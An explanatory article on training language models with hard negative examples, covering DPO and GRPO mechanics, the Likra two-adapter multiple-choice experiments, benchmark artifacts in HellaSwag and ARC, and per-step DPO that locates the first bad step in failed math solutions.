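# Hard negative examples built from plausible reasoning errors, and whether training on them makes language models more robust solvers

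## What a hard negative is and how a model is trained on one

A hard negative is a wrong example that is difficult to tell from a right one. In research on language models, the term usually means a wrong solution to a problem, such as a mathematical solution whose steps look sensible but whose final answer is false. Researchers collect such solutions from the models themselves, write them by hand, or train one model to produce them for another. They then train models on these solutions, on the theory that training on convincing errors makes a model less likely to make them.

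It isn't obvious that training on wrong solutions should make a language model a better solver. Models learn largely by imitating text, so they can pick up the errors in wrong solutions that are used carelessly. Even when the training works, it may help only on problems much like those in the training set. Researchers have tested the idea in quite different ways since 2024, but the same few terms describe most of their experiments.

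A solver is a language model used to solve problems. Most solvers write out step-by-step reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. A correct trace or answer is called a positive, and an incorrect one is called a negative. In practice, researchers usually decide which is which by checking only the final answer, because a computer can compare two numbers far more easily than it can check an argument.

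### One problem and four wrong answers

A shop cuts the price of a $40 item by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. What is the final price? The cut leaves $30, and the increase brings the price to $30 × 1.25 = $37.50. Here are four ways to get the wrong answer.

| Kind of error | Response | What it takes to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Plants take in carbon dioxide." | Seeing that this is not a price |
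| Malformed | Correct working that breaks off before any final answer | Looking for a final answer |
| Arithmetic slip | "The cut leaves $30. $30 × 1.25 = $36.50." | Redoing the multiplication |
| Plausible misconception | "Down 25%, then up 25%. The changes cancel, so $40." | Knowing that the two percentages apply to different amounts |

A filter that looks for a dollar amount on the last line can reject the irrelevant response and the malformed one without understanding percentages. The slip and the misconception both pass, since each ends in a price close to the right one, and rejecting them requires doing part of the problem. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors it seeks as "locally plausible but globally wrong", and criticizes methods that sort solutions by final answer for treating a trivial formatting mistake like a deeply flawed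 chain of reasoning.

Writing $36.50 for $37.50 is a slip in one multiplication, whereas the misconception that "the changes cancel" is a rule that fails every time. A cut and a rise by the same fraction p multiply the price by (1 − p)(1 + p) = 1 − p², which is always less than 1. At 25% the item loses 6.25% of its price, or $2.50. People also follow this rule. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, found that consumers facing several percentage changes in a row treat the percentages as whole numbers, and −25 plus 25 is zero. Teachers know the same mistake as the belief that percentage changes are reversible, as it is called in Mr Barton Maths' *Probing Questions*, a set of classroom exercises.

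A negative built on a misconception could in principle correct many related wrong answers at once, but only if the solver's own errors come from that misconception. A negative is targeted when researchers choose or build it to match a particular error, usually one the model makes. A trace that fools a human reader can still be useless as a target if the solver would never have written it.

A near miss is a negative that differs from a correct solution in one small detail that makes it wrong. The slip is a near miss, and so is the misconception if someone writes it out in full: "25% of $40 is $10, so the price falls to $30. Adding 25% puts $10 back, which makes $40." Everything is right until the second $10. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, use "near-miss" more broadly for any answer that sounds plausible but is incorrect.

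Judging by the final answer also mislabels some traces. A trace that puts the reduced price at $31 and then works out $31 × 1.25 as $37.50 contains two errors, but it passes as a positive because $37.50 is the correct answer. A false negative is a correct solution labeled "incorrect". If the answer key mistakenly says $40, every sound trace becomes a false negative, and a collection of supposed mistakes may contain enough of these to make any lesson drawn from it unreliable.

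### From Winston's arches to hard-negative mining

The idea is much older than language models. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. A year later, Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, went through the arch lesson with his colleague Seymour Papert.

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes a program that is first shown an arch, two upright blocks with a third across the top. The program stores the arch as a network of relations, such as one block supporting another. The second scene is the same except that the uprights touch, and the program matches it to the stored arch. When the teacher replies that this is not an arch, the program compares the two networks, finds that they differ in whether the uprights touch,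 and adds a rule that they must not. The third scene, also not an arch, lacks the support relations, so the program makes support compulsory. The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program widens its description of the top piece from "brick" to "prism".

The non-examples work because each differs from an arch in one main respect, which leaves little ambiguity about what the "no" refers to. A picture of a lone ball is also a non-arch, but it differs from an arch in many ways at once. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the result depended on which examples the teacher picked, the order they came in, and the concepts the program already had, and that a bad order could permanently mislead the program.

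Computer vision adopted hard negatives for a more practical reason. A program that looks for faces or cars checks many patches of each image, and nearly all of them are background. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), there could be as many as 100,000 background patches for every object. Most of those patches are blank sky or bare wall, and a half-trained detector has nothing left to learn from them. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio dealt with this by training in a loop. They trained a face detector on all the faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the negatives, and trained it again.

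The procedure later became known as hard-negative mining. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, describes hard negatives as potential false positives and proves that, for its type of detector, mining can reach the same optimum as training on every patch. The 2016 work moved the search into training. At each step, the detector scores all the candidate regions in an image and learns from those on which it does worst.

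In this tradition, an example is "hard" only relative to a particular detector at a particular point in its training. A patch that causes a false alarm now may be easy after the next round. The same is true of wrong solutions, but more than one judge is involved. A trace can be hard for the solver, which is likely to write it, for a second model that grades solutions, or for a person, and a trace that is hard for one may be easy for another.

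Solvers also differ from object detectors in what they output. A detector outputs yes or no, so it can be trained to output no on a negative example. A solver generates text, and a wrong trace doesn't by itself determine how the solver should be trained on it.

### Two things called a counterexample

Di and colleagues call wrong solutions "critical counter-examples". Here the problem stays the same and the counterexample is a wrong answer to it, such as the trace that ends in $40.

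Elsewhere, "counterexample" refers to a problem. Suppose a solver correctly answers $37.50 to the original price question above, but answers $40 when the question is reworded: "A week after taking 25% off a $40 item, a shop marks up the sale price by 25%." The reworded question is a counterexample to the claim that the solver can do this kind of problem, which is close to what mathematicians mean by the word. The rewording must preserve the answer. If it said that the shop "puts the 25% back on", $40 would be a fair reading and the flaw would be in the question.

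The two senses of "hard negative" lead to different training data. A wrong solution is text the model should learn from or avoid, while an altered problem has its own correct answer, so a researcher can train on it without showing the model a mistake.

### Ways to use a wrong solution

The simplest way to use a hard negative is to train the model to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model so that each token of a given text, a word or piece of a word, becomes more probable given the problem and the tokens before it, whether or not the text is correct. Fine-tuning on the $40 trace therefore makes the model more likely to repeat the error "the changes cancel". Some researchers have nevertheless fine-tuned models on long wrong traces to see what else the models learn from them.

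Labels let a trainer use incorrect traces without requiring the solver to imitate their errors as if they were right. The trainer can put a marker before each trace to show whether it is correct, fine-tune the solver on all the traces, and then ask for solutions under the "correct" marker. Alternatively, the trainer can train a model to predict the label itself. A reward model is trained to score how good a solution is, commonly from pairs in which it must give the better text the higher score.

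**Contrast.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Each pair holds a preferred text and a rejected one for the same problem, here the trace that ends in $37.50 and the trace that ends in $40, and training raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

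L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the problem, y⁺ is the preferred trace and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a trace, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

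The formula comes from an older two-stage procedure. Trainers first fit a reward model to people's preferences, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that at the optimum of the second stage, the reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the problem. Both traces in a pair answer the same problem, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term, and trainers don't need a separate reward model. The difference between the two implicit rewards, called the margin, remains inside σ. Applying σ to it gives the modelled probability that a judge would prefer y⁺ to y⁻.

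Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred trace has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected trace has one of −3. The model now gives the correct trace about seven times its original probability and the wrong trace about a twentieth of its original probability. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so σ(0.5) = 0.622 and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

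DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), scaled by β. The sigmoid term starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.378 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, where the pair has almost no further effect. A pair that contrasts a correct trace with a remark about plants presumably reaches that point sooner than one that contrasts it with a near miss. The basic argument for hard negatives in DPO is that they keep providing a training signal after easy negatives have almost stopped doing so.

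The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making the correct solution less probable. Values of −3 for the preferred trace and −8 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, yet the correct solution is twenty times less probable than it was before training. The risk grows when the two traces share nearly every word, since training can hardly lower the probability of one without lowering that of the other.

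Researchers typically assemble the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) before training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the solver attempts problems during training, a program checks its answers, and each update makes the rewarded attempts more probable. These attempts are on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model being trained generates them, so the negatives are always errors that this solver makes.

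A widely used method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver writes a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 in the original work. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this compares each answer with others in its group and removes the need to train a second network to estimate the solver's expected reward. Suppose six of eight attempts at the price problem end in the correct $37.50 and two end in $40. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for answers that pass the check and 0 for those that fail. With these rewards, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct trace gets an advantage of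 +0.577 and each wrong one gets −1.732. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct traces and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Plain GRPO does not distinguish between kinds of error, so the misconception and the remark about plants both score 0. It also penalizes the whole trace, including the correct step from $40 to $30, which loses as much as the wrong step after it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant, process supervision, that scores each step separately, but it needs a model that can identify which steps are sound. Plain GRPO also cannot correct a misconception that appears in every attempt. If all eight attempts end in $40, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

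**Finding and repairing.** In these tasks, the wrong trace is part of the question. A critic is a model that judges a solution or locates errors in it instead of producing one. Given the longer version of the misconception, it should point to the sentence that puts $10 back. In a repair task, the model also continues from the error to the right answer: 25% of $30 is $7.50, so the price is $37.50. In both tasks the model learns to write correct text, so there is no worry that it will learn to imitate the error. But it is unclear whether skill at inspecting someone else's solution makes a model better at writing its own.

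Di and colleagues also mention work that puts wrong examples in the prompt as warnings. This method involves no training, and its success depends on how well the model already follows instructions.

### Three distances of transfer

A model that gets the price problem right after training on it may have memorized the answer, $37.50. Researchers therefore test the model on other problems, and how they interpret an improvement depends on how much those problems differ from the training set.

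In-domain tests, the closest to the training data, use unseen problems of the same kind. For example, if the price of a $60 jacket falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, the final price is $57.60. A model that succeeds on these tests has learned more than the answer to one problem, though perhaps only a routine for one type of question.

Out-of-domain tests are farther from the training data, as when a model trains on mathematics and is tested on biology or law. Researchers define the term differently, so an out-of-domain gain may be on a different subject or only on other mathematics problems. Di and colleagues train on mathematics, count five sets of mathematics problems as in-domain, and use two sets of science questions, ARC and GPQA-Diamond, as their out-of-domain tests. *DeepSeekMath* uses "in-domain" only for the two problem collections its training questions came from, so it counts even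 other mathematics tests as out-of-domain.

Robustness means staying correct when a problem is new, reworded or accompanied by misleading text. The text can change while the problem stays the same. For example, someone could reword the price question, add a sentence about the item's colour, or mention that a friend got $40, and the answer would still be $37.50. A solver can do well on new problems in their usual form but answer incorrectly when a single misleading sentence is added.

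An alteration can also change the answer, which makes it a particularly good check for hard negatives. Suppose the shop cuts the $40 item by 25%, to $30, and then raises the new price by one third. A third of $30 is $10, so the price returns to $40. A solver that has learned to identify what each change applies to will get this right, but one that has only learned to avoid "$40" after a cut and a rise will get it wrong. Problems in which the two percentages are equal would not reveal this flaw.

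## Near-miss answers against irrelevant ones in multiple-choice tests

If hard negatives help because they are plausible, making them less plausible should shrink the gain. Hamdan and Yuret tested this in March 2025 on multiple-choice questions. Their negatives are answers of a few words with no reasoning, unlike the full-length wrong solutions in other experiments. This let them swap one kind of wrong answer for another while keeping the questions and training procedure the same.

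Most of the experiments use the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of grade-school science questions. One question is which substance is a compound, and the options are sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. The answer is table salt. Salt water is a near miss because it contains compounds but is itself a mixture.

### Scoring an answer with two adapters

Hamdan and Yuret started from Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained two adapters for it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter learned from questions paired with right answers and the other from questions paired with wrong answers. Both used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the negative adapter learned to produce wrong answers. At test time, each candidate answer a to a question q gets the score

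score(a) = log p₊(a|q) − log p₋(a|q)

where p₊ is the answer's probability under the positive adapter and p₋ is its probability under the negative one. The candidate with the highest score wins. Hamdan and Yuret call this likelihood-ratio model Likra. Here is how it might work on the compound question, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | log p₊ | log p₋ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | −4.0 | −5.1 | +1.1 |
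| Salt water | −3.6 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Sodium | −5.0 | −4.4 | −0.6 |
| Chlorine | −5.2 | −4.5 | −0.7 |

Salt water ranks first under the positive adapter alone. But it is even more probable under the negative adapter, so the subtraction moves it to last place. Table salt ranks first instead because it is about three times as probable under the positive adapter as under the negative one (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

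Using separate adapters let Hamdan and Yuret vary the number of negative examples while keeping the positive ones fixed, and adjust the negative adapter's weight in the score. A single model trained with DPO would have mixed the effects of the positive and negative examples. Accuracy peaked when the two adapters had about equal weight.

By Bayes' rule, ranking candidates by this score is the same as ranking them by their odds of being right rather than wrong, to the extent that the adapters have learned what right and wrong options look like. Likra is therefore a classifier built from two text generators. Like other classifiers, it can use any difference between the two classes, including differences in wording unrelated to science.

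### What the wrong answers added

Hamdan and Yuret tested on 1,172 questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, and trained on the other 6,615 ARC questions. In the main experiment, they picked each wrong answer at random from the question's own options. They repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a video caption or a how-to article. The table gives accuracy in percent.

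| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

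On ARC, most of Mistral-7B's gain came suddenly, with nearly 15 points added between 64 and 128 negatives. At eight examples per update, that is only eight more updates. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Right answers hardly seemed to matter, since the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive adapter with the untrained model.

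They then varied the source of the wrong answers. For the compound question, examples include "salt water" from the same question, "reduce the energy requirements" from a different ARC question, and "is playing the piano" from HellaSwag. More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%.

The 70% is less surprising given that all three versions kept the positive adapter, which scores 66.3% alone. Unrelated text therefore added about 4 points, while near misses added about 15. Those 4 points may have little to do with learning from mistakes, because some answers are improbable whatever the question is. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, gives the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) traces the problem to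 the many ways of wording one idea, since a model's probability for a particular string isn't its probability for the idea. A common correction divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question.

An adapter trained on random continuations should learn that the answer doesn't depend on the question. Subtracting its log-likelihood would then make roughly the same correction. The gains are also about the right size. In the published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected, Falcon-7B scores 42.4% when adjusted only for answer length and 47.5% with this correction, while Llama2-7B scores 45.9% and 48.5%. Those scores come from different papers with different set-ups, so the match is only suggestive.

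The other 11 points are better evidence for near misses. Wrong answers from the same question worked better than wrong answers from other ARC questions. A general difference in style between right and wrong options can't explain this, because both kinds come from the same pool of wrong options. They differ in whether they fit the question.

### Was the knowledge already there?

Hamdan and Yuret also tracked how training changed the probability of different answers to the test questions. The positive adapter made right answers more probable but barely lowered the probability of the most tempting wrong option. The negative adapter made wrong options much more probable and irrelevant ARC answers somewhat more probable. It also made right answers less probable, although its fine-tuning had included no right answers. Both adapters made text from HellaSwag less probable.

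They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts needed to answer a different set of questions. They conclude that the model must have learned those facts in its original training, and that the negatives trained it to distinguish true answers from merely plausible ones.

A simple way to check whether Mistral-7B had the knowledge is to change how the questions are presented. Hamdan and Yuret's baseline scores each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. Gu and colleagues list a score of 60.0% for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge with this method. When they showed the same model all the options and asked for a letter, it scored 78.6% without fine-tuning. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, measured a similar rise, from 54.1% to 74.6%. Borchmann estimates that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions are hard to answer without the alternatives. For example,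 one question asks which item has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is correct when the other options are "chicken" and "lizard", but it would be wrong if "elephant" were an option.

So the model already had the knowledge, as Hamdan and Yuret inferred. But their headline gain now looks less impressive, because most of the 21 points were available without any negatives. Likra's 81.2% is under 3 points above the untrained model's score with the options in its prompt. The comparison is not exact, because Hamdan and Yuret put 25 solved examples in the prompt and Gu and colleagues used five chosen by hand. Still, the negative adapter seems to have mostly compensated for a poor way of asking the question.

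This explanation doesn't account for Likra's 96.3% on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues tried both formats there too, and the better of Mistral-7B's two scores was 83.0%, about the same as Hamdan and Yuret's baseline.

### Wrong endings that give themselves away

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the right endings from real captions and articles and generated the wrong ones with OpenAI's original GPT. They then trained a classifier to spot machine-written endings, replaced those it caught with new ones, and repeated the process. Finally, people removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. The procedure resembles hard-negative mining, except that the aim was to build a difficult test.

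The worry about style was justified. On SWAG, the test that HellaSwag replaced, the model BERT scored 86.7% normally and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. When the words of each ending were shuffled as well, it still scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The filtering did not solve the problem for long. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three tests. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, the only one of the three with human-written right answers and machine-written wrong ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on the options alone. It reached 87% on HellaSwag questions it had not trained on, which was higher than the larger Mistral-7B scored with the context.

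Some of the traces are easy to see. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, the same set Hamdan and Yuret tested on. The model flagged implausible constructions in the wrong endings of 85.1% of items, such as a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It also found language errors in 24.1% of right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. The difference between those two rates is partly due to each set having three endings. If every ending had an independent 24.1% chance of an error, about 56% of the sets would contain at least one.

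Likra is well suited to picking up such traces. On HellaSwag, its negative adapter trains only on endings written by GPT, so the score partly measures whether a text reads more like the work of a person or of an early language model. Likra's accuracy is also suspiciously high at 96.3%, above the 95.7% that Zellers and colleagues measured for the majority vote of five people on the validation set. According to annotations that Chizhov and colleagues collected, 8.0% of items have more than one acceptable ending. A solver that judged only whether an ending made sense would have to guess on those items and would get many of them wrong, yet Likra missed only 3.7% of all items.

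This doesn't prove that Likra relied on style. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model able to use a shortcut doesn't necessarily use it when given the question. A direct test would run Likra on HellaSwag with the contexts removed. Until someone runs that test, the HellaSwag gain is poor evidence that near misses improve reasoning.

ARC is a safer test than HellaSwag. According to *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice tests, ARC's questions come from student exams, while every HellaSwag item breaks at least two of 19 standard rules for writing such questions. But exam options can still hint at the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-5 scores 55.7% on ARC when it sees only the options. In one case, another model had to choose between a car engine,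 a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and correctly picked the engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen. This strategy stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

But many of the correct answers given without the question involved more than a trick. The researchers read the reasoning of three models and looked at cases where a model tried to guess the missing question. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 9% of the time when the answer was wrong. Working out a question from its options takes some knowledge of science, so a high score without the question doesn't by itself show that a test is flawed.

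### From ranking answers to working them out

Likra can rank the answers it is given, but its two-adapter design makes generating text difficult. We therefore can't infer from its ARC score whether negatives would help a model solve a problem from scratch. Chandak and colleagues compared choosing an answer with producing one by asking a model the same difficult mathematics questions with and without options. The multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the written answers, at 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options.

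Hamdan and Yuret also trained and tested on questions from the same collection, so their gains are all in-domain. Skill at spotting wrong options can be quite specific to one test. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, it scored 34.6%, not far above chance, even though both tests require the same kind of judgment.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, came closer to testing a solver. They used RLVR to train models that write out their reasoning before choosing an option. The wrong options are part of the question, to catch bad reasoning, and the models are never trained to write them. If the only wrong option is absurd, a model can reason badly and still earn a reward for choosing correctly. If the wrong option is tempting, the same bad reasoning can lead the model to choose it and earn nothing.

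To test this, Guo and colleagues cut each training question down to the right answer and one wrong option, then tested the models on questions with ten options. They measured how tempting a wrong option was by how often a model chose it when answering incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% after training with the least tempting options, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the most tempting. For Qwen2-7B, the figures were 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%. Training with the least tempting options was clearly worse than training with random ones, but using the most tempting options improved on random selection by less than a percentage point.

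The best results came from options that had fooled the model being trained. Options that had fooled DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, did slightly worse than random ones, at 51.1% for Llama and 46.4% for Qwen. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that negatives should match the errors of the model that learns from them.

Even these models learned something about the format as well as the subject. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of options from two to ten. They found that accuracy fell when the test had a different number of options than the training data, and fell further as the difference grew.

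## Locating the first bad step in a model's own failed solutions

Training against a whole failed solution, as plain GRPO does, penalizes its correct steps as well as its errors. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (June 2024) looked for the step where each failed solution goes wrong and trained the solver against that step. This improved the solver as much as adding a lot of training data would have, while training against whole failed solutions brought no gain. Later researchers have borrowed from this work, challenged it and tried to reduce the compute it requires.

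Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with about seven billion parameters each, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, on worked solutions to math problems. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. To make the training data, they showed GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro a problem from one of these sets and asked for a similar new problem with a worked solution. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 of these new problems.

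### Right answers reached through bad steps

Plain fine-tuning (SFT) on these solutions reduced test error, but slowly. Error fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems, so doubling D removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

The solver's own solutions were better training material than those of the stronger models. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 attempts at each problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, kept up to four varied attempts with the right final answer, and trained the original model on those. This procedure, called rejection fine-tuning, performed as well as SFT with about twice as many training problems. Part of the benefit came from having several solutions per problem, but training on even one self-generated solution per problem beat training on one from GPT-4 or Gemini by more than a percentage point. Setlur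 and colleagues suggest that a model can learn text close to what it would write anyway without memorizing it.

As the researchers added more solutions to the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They blame spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in a solution that still reaches the right answer. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. A model's solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then says Betty needs a total of 100 × 2 = $200. It doesn't use that figure afterwards, but takes half of $100 and correctly concludes that she is $5 short.

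This solution passes a final-answer check, so SFT also reinforces the sentence about $200 and trains the model to follow a senseless step with a sound one. On a new problem, the model may write a similar sentence and fail to recover from it.

To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues took spurious steps from failed solutions, ones that usually led to wrong answers, and inserted them at random places in correct solutions. One altered solution, about the weights of a tote bag and a briefcase, includes "so thus Keven is 2 pounds" and still arrives at the right answer. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the SFT model that had supplied the steps. When they then trained this weaker model against bad steps in its own failed solutions, its accuracy rose by more than six points.

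So spurious steps can do damage when there are enough of them. But the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary training data or prove that they caused the earlier decline. Another possible explanation is that extra solutions to the same problems add less and less new information.

### Giving each step a value

The method for finding bad steps uses two quantities from reinforcement learning, value and advantage. The value of a step is the probability that the solver reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. To estimate it, researchers cut the solution off after the step, let the solver complete it several times, and calculate the fraction of completions that succeed. The advantage of a step is its value minus the value of the previous step, which measures how much the step helped or hurt.

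Take the $40 price problem again. Suppose the solver gets it right 80% of the time from scratch, and one of its failures looks like this (the success rates are invented):

| Step | Text | Success rate from here | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "25% of $40 is $10." | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | "So the price falls to $30." | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | "Adding 25% puts $10 back." | 0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | "The final price is $40." | 0 | 0 |

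The algorithm chooses the first step with the lowest value. Steps 3 and 4 tie at zero, so it chooses step 3, whose advantage is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Step 4 states the wrong answer, but its advantage is 0 because the value was already zero after step 3. The algorithm then builds a DPO pair in which the preferred text is a correct solution and the rejected text is the failed solution through step 3. Setlur and colleagues call this per-step DPO.

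A step's value depends on the solver as well as on the mathematics. In another of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49, and the task is to find the price of an apple. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $1. Adding the two equations gives 11x + 9y = 74, which is true but useless, and a solver that writes it down often fails to reach the answer. A low value can therefore mark either a false step or a true one that this solver can't use.

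*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of searching for the first hopeless step. It called this step the "first pit" and defined it as the first step from which none of four completions reaches the right answer. Setlur and colleagues used nearly the same rule in practice. They ran five completions from each step of eight failed solutions per problem and counted a step as promising if any of the five succeeded.

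Five completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate from a step. If the solver would succeed 30% of the time from some step, all five attempts fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the algorithm may then treat a usable step as hopeless. The rule can also miss a nearly fatal step. If the true success rates after four successive steps are 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, success drops most at step 2, but the rule is designed to pick step 3. These errors may not matter much, since Hwang and colleagues raised the number of completions from 4 to 32 and found no improvement on GSM8K or MATH.

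The form of the pair seems to matter more. Hwang and colleagues treat the sound steps before the first bad step as part of the question. The rejected text is then the bad step alone, and the preferred text is a correct completion from the same point. The sound steps appear on both sides of the pair, so their probabilities cancel out of the DPO loss and training doesn't penalize them. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, these pairs gave 78.5% on GSM8K and 37.7% on MATH. When the rejected text also included everything after the bad step, the scores fell to 75.9% and 36.8%. Later steps often contain reasonable arithmetic on a wrong number, so there is little reason to discourage them.

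Setlur and colleagues say they follow this procedure, but their published algorithm pairs the failed opening with a complete correct solution, which may begin differently. In the price example, a correct solution could well start with the same two steps, and their probabilities would cancel. If it started by multiplying $40 by 0.75 instead, training would lower the probability of the two good steps in the failed opening.

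### The link to reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on per-step pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. In that method, a model imitates its own steps but gives more weight to those with high advantages. At the optimum, the new probability of a step is proportional to

π_SFT(step | problem, earlier steps) · exp(A / β)

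where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model from which training starts, A is the step's advantage, and β is the same setting as in the DPO loss.

In the price example, suppose that after step 2 the solver writes the misconception 30% of the time and a correct step that always leads to success 70% of the time. The value before the choice is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7 and +0.3. With β = 0.3, which Setlur and colleagues used for GSM8K, the weights are e^(−0.7/0.3) = 0.097 and e^(0.3/0.3) = 2.72. After rescaling, the probability of the misconception falls from 30% to about 1.5%. The steps before the choice keep their probabilities unless their own advantages are nonzero.

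The theorem assumes that the two texts in each pair share a beginning and differ in the next step, and that the fine-tuned model wrote both the beginning and the two candidate steps. It also assumes that the step with the higher advantage is more likely to be labelled as preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference in advantage. The advantages must be exact, and training must reach the optimum. *GPO* (2025) later restated the result under similar assumptions.

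The main experiments don't meet these conditions. They use rough value estimates, pick the worst step instead of sampling one, and may compare it with a whole solution. The theorem gives a reason to use per-step pairs, but it doesn't guarantee the results on GSM8K or MATH.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the theorem, Setlur and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to find a path through a star-shaped network from the centre to a given endpoint. The only hard part is choosing the first node after the centre, because the model can copy the rest of the path from the description of the network. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly led the model to memorize this choice for the training networks. Per-step DPO, with pairs that shared a beginning, sharply reduced errors on new networks, but this benefit depended on starting it early in fine-tuning, after 60 or 200 updates.

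The method brought no improvement when it was started after 580 updates. By then the model had memorized the training set so well that its completions nearly always succeeded, so the estimated values no longer revealed errors. The method can only find errors that the solver still makes on its training problems.

### What "eight times" measures

Per-step DPO beat SFT on both tests, for both models, at every training set size. Setlur and colleagues summarize the gain as an eightfold increase in data efficiency. For example, per-step DPO with 8,000 problems would do about as well as SFT with 64,000.

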